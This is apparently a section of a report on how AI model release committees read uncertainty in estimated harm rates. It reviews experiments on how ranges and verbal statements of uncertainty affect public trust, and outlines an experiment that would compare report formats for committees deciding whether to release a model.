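Some analysts may leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read an estimate of UK unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some also saw a range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. Their average ratings were:

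| Added to the estimate | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Verbal statement | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the first four experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a verbal statement lowered it by 0.55. A range had almost no effect on trust in the source, while a verbal statement lowered it by 0.21. The researchers then showed readers on the BBC News website different versions of an article about an unemployment rate of 3.9%. The 1,531 participants noticed the uncertainty slightly more if the article gave a range of 3.7% to 4.1%, but trusted the figure and the statisticians just as much.

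These ranges came with a single estimate. In the third experiment, with 1,200 people, one version of an article said that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. It did not significantly reduce trust in the number, although the range is about as wide, relative to the estimate, as the one in the running example. A version that gave only the range reduced trust by about half a point. This suggests that analysts should report both the estimate and the range, but the evidence is weak. The format "116,000 (±99,000)" also reduced trust by about half a point, though it gives the same estimate and range. Trust did not fall significantly when van der Bles and colleagues tested the ± format again in a fourth experiment, on migration.

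Unchanged trust is reassuring only if people have taken in the range. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, compared uncertainty about present and future figures among about 2,300 people. For present figures, people who saw a range rated the number no more uncertain than people who saw none (3.70 against 3.72), whereas a verbal statement of uncertainty raised the rating to 4.54. Van der Bles and colleagues also found, in their second experiment, that halving or doubling the width of a range did not significantly change how uncertain people thought the number was. They suggest that readers had no context for judging whether the range was wide. A release committee would have T as a reference point, so it should find the position of a range easier to interpret.

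People also seem willing to take advice that comes with a range. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 people received advice before forecasting an uncertain event. Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a numerical probability. In all but one of a later set of studies (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023), people were at least somewhat more likely to follow a forecast if it came with a confidence interval.

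An analyst therefore has little reason to hide a range for fear of losing influence. But a range may persuade people even if no evidence supports its ends. EFSA reports that in experiments with forecasts of a hypothetical terrorist attack, people looking back at a forecast found the source more credible if it had given a range. This gives an analyst who expects criticism a reason to make the range wider than the evidence requires. These measures of trust don't show whether readers made better decisions.

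### Sampling error and disagreement about assumptions

The unemployment ranges in the trust experiments were confidence intervals, unlike the range in the running example. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that few experiments separate uncertainty about a fact from uncertainty about a chance event. Even fewer of the experiments described here involve doubt about an analyst's assumptions.

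The closest experiment is a study by Kuhn that EFSA describes. People's environmental attitudes predicted their perceived risk better when Kuhn explained the ends of a range as the conclusions of two sources with opposite biases than when the range was centered on a best estimate. Average perceived risk did not differ between a single estimate and the ranges, so the format mainly affected how far people followed their existing views.

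A company could cause the same split by reporting that its launch team estimates a harm rate of 112 and its critics estimate 668. It would do better to explain that the lower figure assumes 80% of the flags are false alarms and the higher figure assumes 20%. Committee members could then read some of the flags to check how many are false alarms, instead of choosing a side.

In a climate survey, Visschers found that respondents distinguished measurement uncertainty from disagreement in research and from uncertainty about future effects. Wardekker and colleagues found that experts and policy users preferred reports that described different types and sources of uncertainty. These findings support labeling the sampling error and the judge's error separately, but they do not show that readers would act on the difference.

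### How far the results apply to a release committee

Only four of the studies in EFSA's review tested decision-makers, policy advisers or representatives of interest groups. A release committee has more expertise, more time to ask questions and more at stake than a typical participant. The higher stakes could make its members more careful or more inclined to interpret the evidence as supporting the decision they want.

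Studies of professionals suggest that expertise may not be enough. Engineers performed about as well as people without technical training in an experiment with graphs of probability distributions. LeClerc describes another experiment in which clinicians read about a psychiatric patient. Those who read that 10 out of 100 similar patients would commit a violent act thought violence more likely than those who read that the patient had a 10% chance of committing one. A committee might find 334 harmful conversations per 100,000 more worrying than a harm rate of 0.33%. But in the road-salting game, students who saw percentages did not make significantly different decisions from those who saw days in 100.

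The studies of how people read ranges apply most directly to a committee, because its members also have to guess where the harm rate lies between L and U. The weather results apply when the probabilities are well supported. The trust results matter more when the company publishes its report, because most readers can't question the analyst in person as a committee can.

### An experiment that would compare the reports directly

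To test this directly, researchers would recruit people who make these decisions, such as release reviewers, regulators and risk managers, and have them decide in committees. They would randomly assign each committee to one kind of report. For the running example, some committees would see the range of 112 to 668, others the estimate of 339 with a note about its prior, and the rest both. Every committee would have the same flag rate and T. Each could release the model, withhold it, release it to a share of users, or pay for more evidence.

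The hardest part is scoring the decisions, because much of the result depends on the distribution from which the researchers draw the true harm rates. If T is 360, for example, committees that follow the estimate of 339 will do well when the researchers draw the rates from flat priors on the judge's accuracy, but badly when they draw them evenly from the range.

The researchers could avoid this by using real models with hand-labeled conversations. Labeling 31,000 conversations per model at $3 each would cost about $1.9 million for 20 models. Studying a harm ten times as common would reduce this to about $190,000 for the same relative precision. The researchers could then report both the average loss and the largest regret.

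Experimenters could test whether committees understand their reports by giving them a choice that has a correct answer under any prior. They could tell half the committees that their range comes from a small sample, and the other half that it comes from doubt about the judge's accuracy. Each committee would then have a budget to spend on more judged conversations or on human labels. A committee told that the judge's accuracy was in doubt would have misunderstood its report if it bought more judged conversations, because these would not show how accurate the judge is.

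The thresholds should also vary. More evidence could change the decision at a threshold of 450, which is inside the range, but not at 700, which is above it. A committee that sees only the estimate of 339 can't tell which thresholds are inside the range, so it might pay for labels it doesn't need or skip labels it does need.

To test for wishful reading, the researchers could offer some committees a bonus for each model they release. If the bonus increased releases more among committees that saw only a range than among those that also saw a single estimate, the estimate would be limiting wishful reading. The researchers should also include estimates based on badly chosen priors, to see whether committees that saw both the range and the estimate noticed the problem or followed the estimate anyway.

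If the effect were as large as that of percentages in the road-salting game, the experiment would need about 28 independent decision-makers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups at the 5% level. If the effect were half as large, each group would need about 110. Members of a committee influence each other, so each committee would count as one decision-maker, and a full test with three groups could need more than 300 committees. A company could start with individual reviewers and add group discussion later.
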